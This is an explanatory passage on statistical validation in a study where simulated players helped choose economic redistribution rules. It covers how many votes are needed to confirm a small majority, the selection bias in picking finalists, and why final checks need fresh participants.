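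Smaller leads take far more votes to confirm. The virtual players gave the planner's rule 51.5 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, and detecting a majority that small would take about 8,700 independent votes. The researchers' simulations led them to expect a close contest, and they collected about 1,750 votes for it, more than for the others. That was enough only because real players preferred the planner's rule by more than predicted.

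The final check should use people who did not help choose the finalists. Suppose the city picked the best of 20 equally popular versions after surveying 500 residents about each. The winner's result would be about 4.2 points too high on average. If the city asks the winner's 500 respondents again, most will repeat their answers and most of the false lead will return. If it combines their old answers with those of 500 new people, about 2.1 points of the false lead will remain. A simulator trained on the first survey could pass on the same error, because the search would favor versions that those residents happened to like.

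Koster, Balaguer and colleagues kept lists to exclude earlier participants for this kind of reason. Because they recruited over several months on two websites and stored no identities, they could not be certain that everyone was new.
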